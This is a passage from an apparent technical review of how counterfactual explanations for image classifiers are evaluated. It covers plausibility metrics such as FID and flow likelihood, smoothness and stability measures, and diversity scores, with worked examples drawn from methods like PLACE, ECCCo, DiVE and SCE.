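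FID also depends on which network supplies the features. Inception was trained on photographs and is a poor fit for handwritten digits, so for MNIST Sevellec and colleagues take the features from the classifier they are explaining. This is convenient, but specks that make this classifier output 9 do so by changing its features, so they may also make the image resemble a 9 when FID compares those features. A separately trained digit classifier would be safer.

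Sample size also limits FID. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and Sevellec and colleagues consider class-by-class FID unreliable on it. FID uses 2,048 Inception features, but 50 images can capture their variation in at most 49 independent directions.

### Likelihood under a normalizing flow

A *normalizing flow* is a network that estimates a density for each individual image or code. It converts its input into a point in a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, by a function F that can be run backwards. Because F is invertible, the density of the input follows exactly from the density of the converted point:

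$$\log p(z\mid y_t)=\log p_0\big(F(z)\mid y_t\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here p₀ is the simple distribution for the target class, and the last term corrects for how much F stretches or squeezes the space around z.

Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, build an explainer, PLACE, around this density. An autoencoder compresses the original image x into a code z. PLACE then searches for a new code z′, which the autoencoder decodes into the counterfactual image x′, by minimising

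$$\lambda_1\max(0.5+\epsilon-p(y_t\mid x'),\,0)+\lambda_2\|z-z'\|_2-\lambda_3\log p_F(z'\mid y_t)+\lambda_4\,LPIPS(x,x')$$

The first term falls to zero once the classifier being explained gives the target class a probability slightly above one half. The second and fourth terms keep the result close to the original, and the third favours codes to which the flow assigns a high likelihood for the target class.

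On MNIST, the average log density was −120.66 for PLACE, compared with −134.11 for CLARITY and −135.67 for REVISE, two earlier explainers that also search among codes. With natural logarithms, the 13.45 gap between PLACE and CLARITY corresponds to a density about 700,000 times higher. But PLACE had an advantage, because the flow that scored the images was the one it had been optimising. The result shows that the search works, but scores from a second, separately trained flow would be better evidence that the images are plausible.

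The results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are harder to interpret. The task was to change whether a face is smiling, and all three methods always changed the label.

| Explainer | Log density (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLACE | −1950.56 | 124.27 | 0.210 |
| CLARITY | −2210.19 | 105.01 | 0.244 |
| REVISE | −1909.05 | 442.67 | 0.952 |

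REVISE has the highest density and by far the worst FID, while CLARITY has the lowest density and the best FID. Because the two metrics reverse the order of the methods, they are unlikely to measure plausibility in the same sense. Lenkiewicz and colleagues say that only PLACE satisfies plausibility constraints, but on these faces it came second on the measure that its loss includes.

One possible reason is that the flow scores the code rather than the picture, and the decoder can turn a likely code into a poor image. Another is that the most probable point in a high-dimensional space need not be typical. In a bell-shaped distribution with 784 independent dimensions of variance 1, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away from it. A search that maximised density alone would move toward the centre and could return a bland image unlike any real one. Flow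 likelihood therefore approximates probability within the target class, but it can miss both realism and typicality.

None of these measures captures reachability. IM1 and source FID use the original's class, but none of the measures compares a counterfactual image with its own original. Researchers usually rely on a separate closeness score for that, such as the LPIPS column above. Closeness is only a rough substitute for reachability, because a face made five years younger is closer to the original than one made thirty years older, but the person could only come to look like the older one.

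### Should counterfactual images have to be plausible?

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* treats plausibility as necessary for an explanation to be useful in practice. A viewer who sees specks on a 7 cannot put them into words or predict what the classifier will do with the next digit. Plausibility matters even more when someone intends to act on the explanation. A rejected loan applicant who follows the advice should end up resembling people who repaid their loans. Otherwise, the bank may have been right to refuse.

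Altmeyer and colleagues order the priorities differently. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST to over 90% accuracy and used three explainers to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost identical to the original, a second method returned what looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7. But REVISE relies on a separate generative model, so its convincing 7 may hide a weakness in the classifier that the adversarial-looking image correctly reveals.

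They therefore want counterfactuals to be "faithful first, plausible second". Their explainer, ECCCo, has no separate generative model. It looks for images that the explained classifier itself scores highly for the target class, with low uncertainty. To measure faithfulness, they generate images by starting from noise and repeatedly raising the classifier's score for the target class, with a little randomness at each step. They compute the same average distance as for implausibility, but to these generated images instead of real ones.

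On MNIST, with the simple network, ECCCo had the lowest unfaithfulness of the five methods, at 0.243, and the highest implausibility, at 0.420. REVISE had an unfaithfulness of 0.248 and an implausibility of 0.301. We would expect this pattern if the classifier relied on implausible features, but the difference in faithfulness is tiny, and on a better image network the two methods tied at an unfaithfulness of 0.248. A variant of ECCCo that searches only along the main directions in which digits vary was almost as plausible as REVISE, with an implausibility of 0.306, and its unfaithfulness was only slightly higher than ECCCo's, at 0.246. Favoring faithfulness may therefore not require giving up much plausibility.

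The tabular results support the argument better. On California housing data, ECCCo gave more plausible explanations for networks that had also learned to model what their inputs look like. Its implausibility score was 0.69 for a group of these networks and 1.94 for an ordinary group. CounterFlow's results on photographs are similar. When Sevellec and colleagues replaced the explained classifier with an adversarially robust one, target FID improved from 62.54 to 55.72, though validity fell to 83.5%.

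A defender of plausibility can reply that explanations made of specks are accurate but uninformative. Almost every ordinary network responds to specks on almost every image, so they reveal a general weakness but little about why the network labeled this digit 7. This seems right for a viewer who wants to understand one decision. But for an engineer deciding whether to trust the network at all, the general weakness may be the most important finding. An explainer that must always return a plausible image cannot reveal that weakness, so it would be better to show the engineer the results both with and without the plausibility condition.

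Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, propose changing the classifier instead of the explainer. During training, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for the current classifier and compare them with real examples of the target class. One loss term penalises the classifier when the two differ, and another trains it to resist unfinished counterfactuals, which serve as adversarial examples. They report that this training reduced implausibility by up to 90% and made the classifiers more robust. If the method works as well for large image classifiers, a simple search could return plausible images without a generative model. The method doesn't help explain a classifier that is already in use, because the retrained one may make its decisions for different reasons.

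## What does smoothness mean, and what does it show?

Researchers who call their counterfactuals smooth may mean any of three properties. *Image smoothness* means that neighbouring pixels in a single picture vary together, without scattered noise. Researchers use it as evidence that an explainer has not simply added specks. *Path smoothness* means that a sequence of pictures leads from the original to the counterfactual in small steps, which should show how the decision changes as a feature appears or disappears. *Stability* means that an explainer gives similar results for similar inputs. If two people write almost the same 7, a stable explainer changes both in almost the same way, which suggests that the explanation does not depend on trivial details.

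An explainer can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, an explainer that produces smooth images is still unstable if it turns two nearly identical 7s into clean 9s but closes the loop with a curve in one and a straight bar in the other.

### Smooth images

*Total variation* is the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels, where i is the row and j the column:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\big)$$

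Suppose an explainer turns twenty black pixels white in an empty part of the image. If they form a bar two pixels by ten, total variation rises by 24, the length of the bar's outline. If they are isolated specks, each one adds 4 and the total rises by 80. Adding total variation to the explainer's loss therefore discourages specks. But a blank image has the lowest possible score, 0, and halving an image's contrast halves its total variation, so a faded 9 scores better than a crisp one.

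Geographers use a statistic called *Moran's I* to measure whether nearby places have similar values. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, apply it to the pixels of counterfactual images:

$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here n is the number of pixels, x̄ is their mean brightness, w_ij is the weight for pixels i and j, and W is the sum of all the weights. Kareem and colleagues use "queen" weights (named after the chess piece), which are 1 for the eight pixels around a given pixel and 0 for all others. The product in the numerator is positive if two neighbours are both brighter or both darker than average, and negative if one is brighter and the other darker. Scores range from −1 to 1. A score close to 1 means that neighbours match, a score around 0 means that the pattern looks random, and a score of −1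 means that neighbours are perfectly opposed.

With queen weights, however, even a perfect checkerboard scores about 0. Each pixel differs from the four that share an edge with it but matches the four that touch its corners, so the products cancel. The checkerboard would score −1 if only the edge-sharing pixels counted.

Kareem and colleagues illustrate the measure with a handwritten 7 that several explainers altered towards a 3. The original scores 0.723. The image from Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method has a checkerboard patch in its bottom right corner and scores 0.451. Three explainers built on a GAN produced images that score 0.685, 0.717 and 0.728. The prototype method also scored lowest on average across many MNIST images and target classes, at 0.50, while the other four methods in the study averaged between 0.68 and 0.70.

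A low score is a useful warning of visible noise, but a high score is much weaker evidence that an image looks like a real digit. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so a meaningless blur can score higher than a real digit. A 28-by-28 image that fades evenly from black on the left to white on the right scores about 0.94, well above the original 7.

Moran's I can also miss the faint specks of an adversarial example. Suppose the brightness of the original's pixels has a variance of 0.1, and an explainer makes every pixel 0.05 brighter or darker at random. If we ignore the limits at black and white, this adds 0.0025 to the variance and, on average, nothing to the products of neighbouring pixels. The score falls only from 0.723 to about 0.705. Consistent with this calculation, a version of Wachter's search with no generative model averaged 0.68 on MNIST, almost the same score as the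 explainers built on a GAN.

Kareem and colleagues also tried the absolute difference between the original's score and the counterfactual's. This accounts for some subjects being naturally rougher than others, as gravel is rougher than sky. But unchanged copies get the best score, 0, as with an FID computed against the originals. Kareem and colleagues found this version less informative and noted that a small difference may only mean that the two images are nearly the same.

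### Smooth paths

A single counterfactual image shows where a change ends. A sequence can also show how much of the change the classifier needed. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator to produce such sequences for classifiers with two classes. The user supplies an image x and a desired change δ in the classifier's probability, and the generator should return an image x_δ that satisfies

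$$f(x_\delta)\approx f(x)+\delta$$

The method divides the range of probabilities into equal bins, so a step of 0.1 gives ten bins. An encoder compresses the original image into a code, and the generator draws a new image from that code and the requested bin's number. The generator is trained as a GAN to keep its images realistic. Other loss terms encourage it to return the original when the requested change is zero, and to restore the original when the user reverses a change.

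Another term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the requested probability q with the probability p that the classifier actually gives:

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the user asks for 0.5 and the classifier gives 0.55, this term is about 0.005. If the classifier gives 0.95, it is about 0.83. The generator therefore learns to produce images that get intermediate classifier outputs, as well as images that change the class. Singla and colleagues compare control over δ to a "tuning knob". *DISSECT* (2021), which uses the method as a baseline, notes that it finds only one way to change the outcome. For example, if closing the loop and curling the tail would each turn a 7 into a 9, the sequence might show only one of these changes.

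One way to check such a sequence is to plot the obtained probability against the requested one. A straight diagonal line shows that the generator produces images with the requested probabilities. It does not show that the classifier responds gradually to the visible feature, because training spaces the images by their probabilities. If the classifier responded abruptly, the images for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would look almost identical, since a tiny change in the image would shift the probability from one value to the next. To judge whether the response is gradual, the viewer would have to compare how much the image changes at each step.

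Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, use a simpler method for chest X-rays. They train an autoencoder separately from the classifier, so the method works with an existing classifier whose gradients are available. The encoder E turns an X-ray x into a code z = E(x), which they shift before the decoder D turns it into an image:

$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda)$$

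The derivative gives the direction in which a small change to the code raises the classifier's prediction fastest. A positive λ exaggerates the features behind a diagnosis and a negative λ reduces them. Cohen and colleagues decode images over a range of λ values and join them into a short animation. One animation shows a heart that the classifier labels as enlarged growing and shrinking.

Cohen and colleagues also plot the classifier's prediction against λ to show how the output changes along the path. The curves differ across three classifiers with the same autoencoder, and the researchers take the curves' smoothness as a sign that the autoencoder's codes represent the images well. To choose the range of λ, they search for values that lower the prediction by 30% and raise it by 5%. A prediction of 0.9 would fall to about 0.6, still above the usual threshold of 0.5. An animation can therefore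 be a helpful explanation without containing a valid counterfactual image.

The start of the path also needs checking, because the image at λ = 0 is the autoencoder's reconstruction, not the original X-ray. For X-rays labelled as showing an enlarged heart, one classifier's average prediction was 0.53 on the originals and 0.40 on the reconstructions, so part of the change in output happened before the animation began. A plot should therefore include the prediction for the original as a separate point.

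### Gradual morphs and abrupt decisions

Suppose a sequence of eleven equally spaced images turns the handwritten 7 into a 9. The twenty pixels of the closing stroke become 0.1 brighter at each step, so every step changes the image by an L1 distance of 2. The table shows the probability that two imaginary classifiers assign to "9".

| Image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
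| Abrupt classifier | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradual classifier | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The animation looks gradual and is the same for both classifiers, but the abrupt classifier's output changes only once, between images 5 and 6, when the stroke's brightness rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The plot shows this single change, whereas a viewer who saw only the pictures might conclude that every increase in brightness made a 9 more likely. Adding images between 5 and 6 would show whether the probability climbs steeply there or in several smaller jumps.

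A generator can produce a gradual morph whatever the classifier does. Many generators are trained so that a small change to the code makes only a small change to the picture. If K is the largest factor by which a generator G can magnify a change in its code, then splitting a straight path from code z₀ to code z_N into N equal steps gives

$$\|G(z_{k+1})-G(z_k)\|\le K\|z_{k+1}-z_k\|=\frac{K\|z_N-z_0\|}{N}$$

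With enough steps, the explainer's developers can make each change as small as they want. The classifier f does not appear in this bound. f may help determine where the path ends, as in progressive exaggeration, but the smoothness of the pictures comes from the generator.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the smoothness of the transitions depended on the size of the autoencoder's code, even though the classifier stayed the same. With large codes, the transitions no longer looked smooth, and the changes appeared unrelated to the disease. With smaller codes, the heart's size changed more clearly, although very small codes lost details such as the ribs.

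*GANMEX* (2020) reports a more serious failure with a GAN that had learned the classes separately from the classifier under study. When the researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random values, layer by layer, the GAN's images did not change, so they could not have been specific to the classifier. Cohen and colleagues' method did better on a similar test. They reduced each animation to a map of the largest change at each pixel, and this map changed faster than three kinds of heat map as they randomised the classifier. The direction of their path depends on the classifier, although its visual smoothness comes largely from the autoencoder.

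Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, try to make the steps of the morph correspond to steps in the decision. Their explainer, Mirror-CFE, works with the features from which the classifier's last layer computes its output. For two classes, the boundary in this feature space is flat, and they treat it as a mirror. If z_s contains the original's features, w is the difference between the two classes' weights, and b is the difference between their biases, the path to the mirror image is

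$$z_k=z_s-2k\,\frac{w^\top z_s+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

At k = 0 this gives the original features, at k = 0.5 it reaches the boundary, and at k = 1 the probabilities of the two classes have swapped. The score that separates the classes changes by the same amount at each step. The gradual classifier's row in the table starts from a probability of 0.05 and uses eleven equally spaced values of k.

The generator must still turn these features into images that the classifier scores the same way. Chowdhury and colleagues use a Kullback–Leibler loss for this too. When they also used an ordinary closeness loss, the generator began to make adversarial examples, so they replaced that loss with one that keeps relative distances between images similar to those between features. They believe doctors would find such smooth transitions more useful than a single counterfactual image. This would require the features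 on the path to correspond to changes a doctor can recognise, which an even rise in probability does not guarantee.

### Stability

A common way to measure stability divides the difference between two explanations by the difference between their inputs. For two images x₁ and x₂, and changes e(x) = c(x) − x made by an explainer c, the ratio is

$$S(x_1,x_2)=\frac{\|e(x_1)-e(x_2)\|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}$$

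The function e is *Lipschitz continuous* if this ratio never exceeds some fixed number for any pair of inputs. A low ratio means that similar inputs receive similar changes, but it does little to show that the changes are correct. An explainer that adds the same stroke to every digit gets a ratio of 0 even if the stroke never changes the label.

A high ratio isn't always a fault either. Suppose that a single number describes each image, and that a classifier labels an image 7 if its number is negative and 9 if it is positive. An explainer moves every input to a clear example of the other class, at 1 or −1. It changes −0.01 by +1.01 and 0.01 by −1.01. The changes differ by 2.02 and the inputs by 0.02, so the ratio is 101. Both changes are still right, because the inputs lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary and have to move in opposite directions to switch class.

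Jumps can also happen far from a boundary. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider a classifier that gives one label to points inside a circle of radius 1 and another to points outside it. The nearest counterfactual for a point inside lies straight outwards from the centre. The points (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are 0.02 apart, but their counterfactuals are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The changes needed to reach them differ by 1.98, which is 99 times the distance between the original points. This ratio grows without limit as the points move closer to the centre. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and no choice among them removes the jump.

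The same problem can arise with images. Fokkema and colleagues describe an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If they are equally bright, the user can either lighten or darken the background. If the background of a rejected picture is very slightly darker than the person, the closest acceptable picture has a dark background, and if it is very slightly lighter, the closest has a light one. Two pictures that look the same can therefore receive opposite advice, and both pieces of advice will work.

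### What Fokkema and colleagues prove

*Recourse* is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing the input. Fokkema and colleagues assume that a user can move an input by at most a distance δ. They call an explanation *recourse sensitive* if it points towards an input within that distance that gives a good enough outcome, whenever one exists. Their definition covers heat maps that assign a signed number to each pixel, as well as counterfactuals, which they represent by the change x′ − x.

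Their main theorem is that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous classifier for which no explanation method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. A method with a bounded Lipschitz ratio is continuous, so no recourse-sensitive method for that classifier can have such a bound.

They explain the idea of the proof with the function f(x) = x². Suppose that a user wants to raise f by at least 1 and can move a distance of at most 2. Moving right works only from x = −0.75 upwards:

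$$(x+2)^2-x^2=4x+4\ge 1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x\ge -0.75$$

By symmetry, moving left works only up to x = 0.75. A recourse-sensitive explanation must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between those points. A zero gives the user no direction, even though moving either way would work there, so an explanation cannot be both recourse-sensitive and continuous in this example.

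Some classifiers do not have this problem. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the nearest counterfactual is both recourse sensitive and continuous when the region with the desired label is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region is convex for a linear classifier with two classes. Kareem and colleagues therefore overstate the earlier theorem when they cite it as showing that counterfactuals "can never be fully robust".

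The theorem doesn't establish how often such jumps occur in image networks, but Fokkema and colleagues expect problems with most non-trivial models. With unrestricted changes and a preferred class, inputs that are exactly equally far from two nearest counterfactuals form a set of zero volume. Jumps can still affect other inputs, because each input in that set has a neighbourhood where a small difference can switch the explanation.

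An explainer can get around the impossibility by returning a set of options instead of one. In the profile picture example, the user would see one image with a darker background and one with a lighter one. Slightly changing the original might change their order without removing either option. This seems better than forcing the explainer to be stable, since an average of the two changes could leave the background as it was.

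An inspector can check a suspicious jump between two images by applying each image's change to the other image and running the classifier again. If both changes work on both images, the explainer probably switched between two good options. Running the explainer twice on the same image, with different random starting points, would show whether its randomness caused the difference.

### Smoothing the classifier's gradient

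Bender and colleagues call their explainer the *Smooth Counterfactual Explorer* (SCE) because it smooths the classifier's *gradient field*, the directions that a search follows to change the classifier's output. The name does not refer to any of the three properties. Like other diffusion-based explainers, SCE uses a generative model to keep the search close to realistic images. Bender and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because a classifier's output can also fluctuate erratically among realistic images. A search may exploit one of these fluctuations to change the label, or get stuck in one.

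Suppose that the target-class score along some direction t is

$$s(t)=t+0.3\sin(20t)$$

The score rises overall, but its slope swings between −5 and 7. A search that starts at 0 and follows the slope upwards in tiny steps stops near t = 0.09, where the score is only about 0.38. The slope averages 1 over one full wave, so a search that followed this average would keep going and could reach a score of 1 or more.

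In principle, SCE replaces each gradient with a weighted average of the gradients around it:

$$\vec g=(\nabla f)*k$$

Here k contains the weights, and the asterisk means averaging with them at every point. Doing this directly for a large network would take too much computation, so Bender and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to reproduce the classifier's outputs. The training includes adversarial examples, less extreme labels and blends of pairs of images, and the surrogate uses functions with fewer sharp bends. SCE follows the surrogate's gradients but stops only when the original classifier's output crosses the chosen threshold.

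On artificial images of a square against a plain background, SCE changed the label in 100% of cases, but without smoothing the gradient it did so in only 2%. The difference is large, but it comes from one simple data set. Even with smoothing, SCE can change the label less often than its rivals. On the task of changing whether a face is smiling, it did so in 81% of cases, while three rivals did so in 99% or 100%.

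SCE's smoothing step can help the search find a feature that affects the classifier over a wide range of images, but it doesn't make the resulting picture smooth. SCE also restores original pixels in parts of the image to keep its changes few, which can leave a sharp edge between changed and unchanged areas, and the picture can have high total variation. The smoothing step also doesn't require similar inputs to receive similar changes.

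This raises the same difficulty as Augustin and colleagues' robust helper. If the small fluctuations are accidents of training, following the surrogate helps reveal what the classifier mainly responds to. But if they affect its decisions on real images, the surrogate may steer the search away from behaviour an engineer needs to know about. Comparing searches with and without the surrogate on the same images would help show how much the smoothing has changed the explanation.

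## What does variation across inputs and target classes show?

Suppose a figure shows five handwritten 7s redrawn as 9s, and all five have the same curved stroke across the top. These explanations lack variation *between inputs*. Another figure might show one 7 redrawn as a 9, a 1 and a 2, which is variation *between target classes*. A third might show the same 7 redrawn as a 9 five times with different random noise, which is variation *between runs*.

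Comparing inputs can show whether the classifier uses the same feature throughout a class. Comparing target classes helps separate the features that made the classifier label a digit 7 from those that would change the label to 9. If the explainer shortens the top bar for every target, the bar probably supports the label 7. A closing stroke that appears only when the target is 9 is better evidence about the label 9. Comparing runs shows how much of an edit depends on chance. With only two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, each image has one possible target, so only inputs and runs can vary.

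### When every face gets the same edit

If an explainer opens the mouth of every face to make it "smiling", the classifier may rely on open mouths, or the generator may always draw smiles that way, whatever the classifier responds to. The pictures would look the same in both cases.

A generator can produce much of an edit by itself. When Sevellec and colleagues trained CounterFlow without the loss term that rewards the target label, 68.9% of its CIFAR-10 images still received that label. The classifier was used only to sort the training photographs into classes, and the network learned to turn one kind of photograph into another. In most of the paths they print for the complete method, the label changes early and the remaining steps make the new object more convincing, so much of the visible edit in the final image was not needed to change the label.

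To find out where a repeated edit comes from, researchers can keep the images and the explainer fixed and change the classifier:

1. Train two classifiers so that they rely on different features.
2. Run the same explainer on both, with the same generator, images, target classes and random noise.
3. Count how often the feature in question changes under each classifier.

If the counts differ, the difference must come from the classifiers, because nothing else changed. If the counts are the same although the classifiers rely on different features, the edit probably comes from the generator. Comparing two ordinary classifiers would be less informative, since they might rely on the same features. Replacing a classifier's weights with random values, as in the *GANMEX* test, is an extreme version of this comparison.

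In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) ran a comparison of this kind on celebrity photographs. They trained one smile classifier on data in which the men smiled and the women did not, and another on data without this bias. They applied their explainer, DiVE, to both classifiers. A separately trained network, or *oracle classifier*, judged the gender of each face. The shares in the table are out of the images that changed label.

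| Target | Classifier | Judged male | Gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Biased | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Smiling | Unbiased | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Not smiling | Biased | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Not smiling | Unbiased | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The edits explain only part of the drop from 0.89 to 0.42. If 89% of the final faces were male and only 22% had changed gender, at least 67% were male to begin with, compared with at most 52% for the unbiased classifier. The two rows therefore cover different sets of faces, probably because the classifiers gave the originals different labels and because only successful edits counted. The last column is a fairer comparison. Gender changed about twice as often with the biased classifier when the target was "smiling", and five times as often when it was "not smiling". DiVE's generator was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the gender edits came from the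 classifier.

The images still understate the bias. On the scale used in the last column, Rodríguez and colleagues estimate the biased classifier's actual dependence on gender at 0.75 and 0.67. Progressive exaggeration, the earlier method of Singla and colleagues, changed gender in 12% of the "smiling" images for the biased classifier and 7% for the unbiased one. A reader looking at a few of those images could easily miss the difference.

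It is also useful to keep the classifier fixed and compare two explainers. In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) study a classifier that labels photographs private or public. Their explanations are words rather than images. An explainer removes a concept such as "driver, photo" from the classifier's numerical representation of a photograph and checks whether the label changes. They measure the diversity of explanations for one photograph separately from the diversity across photographs, and they call the recurrence of nearly identical explanations across many photographs *explanation collapse*.

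CounTEX, an earlier explainer that chooses from a fixed list of concepts, showed this kind of repetition. Baia and Cavallaro's own explainer takes its concepts from each photograph and gave more varied explanations for the same classifier. CounTEX's repetition therefore came from the explainer, although Baia and Cavallaro tested their own version of CounTEX because its code was not public. They also found that the inputs can be a third source of repetition. On one of their two data sets, most of their explainer's concepts concerned nudity and intimate moments because most of the private photographs in that set showed them. An inspector should therefore check that the inputs are varied before blaming the classifier or the explainer.

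### Measuring diversity between runs

Diffusion explainers add random noise, so running one again usually gives a different image. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which introduced LDCE, shows five runs that edited the same photograph in different ways. The paper recommends generating counterfactuals from several random starting points, since a single run may show only one of the features that can change the label.

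The usual diversity score is the average LPIPS distance between all pairs of N counterfactual images for one input:

$$D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}LPIPS(x'_i,x'_j)$$

In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) used five runs, giving ten pairs. Their diffusion explainer, DiME, scored 0.213, while DiVE scored 0.044 and a variant of it scored 0.086, even though DiVE is designed to search for different counterfactuals and DiME relies on chance. The researchers included images that failed to change the label, to measure how widely each method explores. The score therefore doesn't show how many different *valid* explanations a method can find.

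LPIPS also counts differences that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose, for simplicity, that it used a single layer, and the mouth covered 4% of positions and the background 50%. If two runs produce different mouths, with a difference of 0.5 at each mouth position, the distance is 0.02. If they produce the same mouth but their backgrounds differ by 0.1 at each position, the distance is 0.05. The second pair scores as more diverse, although its two images give the same explanation.

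This happens in practice. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) introduced ACE, another diffusion explainer, which scored 0.110. The paper attributes part of DiME's higher score to changes in regions that should have stayed the same, such as the background. Varying the noise settings raised ACE's own score to 0.144 with no change to the classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) likewise reports that its more diverse explanations involved bigger changes and were of lower overall quality.

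An average pairwise distance can also hide duplicates. If two of three counterfactuals are identical and the third is at distance d from both, the average is two thirds of d. *GradCFA* (2026), which works on tabular data, builds a matrix of the similarity between every pair, calculated as 1/(1 + distance), and bases its score on the determinant. If two counterfactuals are identical, the matrix has two identical rows, so the determinant is 0 however far away the third one is.

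Bender and colleagues measure diversity in terms of what changed. For faces, another network scores 40 attributes, such as hair colour and smiling, before and after each edit. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in these scores for two counterfactuals of the same face, then

$$\text{Diversity}=1-\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|}$$

Two edits score 0 if both change only the smile, even if one changes it much more than the other, and 1 if one changes only the smile and the other only the hair. On the smile task, SCE scored 0.73, compared with 0.42 for DiME and 0.19 for ACE. SCE blocks each new search from repeating earlier edits. For one face, it removed the label "smiling" in two ways, by covering the smile with heavy make-up and by outlining the face in black without touching the smile.

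This score ignores most background noise, but it depends only on the direction of the changes, not their size. Two random directions in 40 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so their score is typically within about 0.16 of 1. Two edits that barely alter any attribute could therefore score as highly diverse, so a high score is convincing only if the attributes also changed by a visible amount.

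### How DiVE looks for different reasons

DiVE searches for several counterfactuals at once. It works with an autoencoder whose training encourages each number in an image's code z to control a separate feature, such as hair or glasses. DiVE then looks for n changes ε₁, …, εₙ to this code. Its loss has the usual terms for the output and the distance from the original, plus a third that penalises changes that point in similar directions:

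$$\mathcal L_{div}=\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\frac{\epsilon_i^\top\epsilon_j}{\|\epsilon_i\|_2\,\|\epsilon_j\|_2}\right)^2}$$

The penalty is 0 for two changes at right angles and about 1.41 for two that point the same way. Because the terms are squared, opposite directions get the same penalty as identical ones, so adding glasses and removing them count as the same kind of change.

Different directions in the code can still produce the same visible change, because several of its numbers may affect the smile. Rodríguez and colleagues also object to explanations that they call *trivial* because they reveal nothing unexpected, such as adding a smile to change the output of a smile classifier. They therefore use a quantity called Fisher information to estimate how strongly each number in the code affects the classifier's output. They divide the numbers into groups and let each counterfactual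 change only one group. If the numbers that control the smile are all in one group, the other counterfactuals have to change the output in some other way. The best version puts numbers that jointly affect the output in the same group.

In the DiVE evaluation, a counterfactual is non-trivial if it changes the classifier's label but not the oracle's. In one example, DiVE produced four counterfactuals of a bald man, and he was still bald in two of them although the classifier's label had changed. For a classifier of young faces, 51.1% of counterfactuals from the best version of DiVE were non-trivial, compared with 43.5% for basic DiVE and 5.1% for progressive exaggeration. By Freiesleben's criterion, these non-trivial images are adversarial examples, since the classifier gets them wrong. They are more useful than counterfactuals that change only specks, because a person can often see and name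 what changed.

DiVE is a good way to search for unexpected weaknesses, but its output is a poor guide to how often the classifier uses each feature, because it is designed to steer most of its counterfactuals away from the most influential features. Counterfactuals that changed hats, beards and skin tone would show that these features can matter, but the classifier might still rely on the mouth in nearly every ordinary case.

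### What happens when researchers try every target class

Kareem and colleagues tested five explainers on nine network architectures, six for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. For each of 100 images, they targeted all nine other classes. Two of the explainers were the prototype method and a version of Wachter's search. The other three search among the images a GAN can produce. Min-Edit looks for any such image that gets the target label, and C-Min-Edit also tries to keep it close to the original. PIECE identifies features of the original that would be unusual in the target class and changes them.

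In the table, "all targets" is the percentage of attempts that succeeded within the time limit, and "at least one" is the percentage of images for which at least one target succeeded.

| Explainer | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.65 | 98.82 | 99.30 | 100.00 |
| Prototype method | 67.21 | 100.00 | 65.78 | 100.00 |
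| Min-Edit | 61.69 | 97.64 | 98.48 | 100.00 |
| Wachter-style search | 60.55 | 76.60 | 91.74 | 100.00 |
| PIECE | 27.22 | 78.79 | 75.48 | 99.00 |

On MNIST, PIECE succeeded in 27.22% of its attempts but reached at least one target for 78.79% of images. The prototype method succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts and at least once for every image. With nine attempts per image, at least one success is likely even when most attempts fail. If each attempt had an independent 27.22% chance of success, about 94% of images would have at least one.

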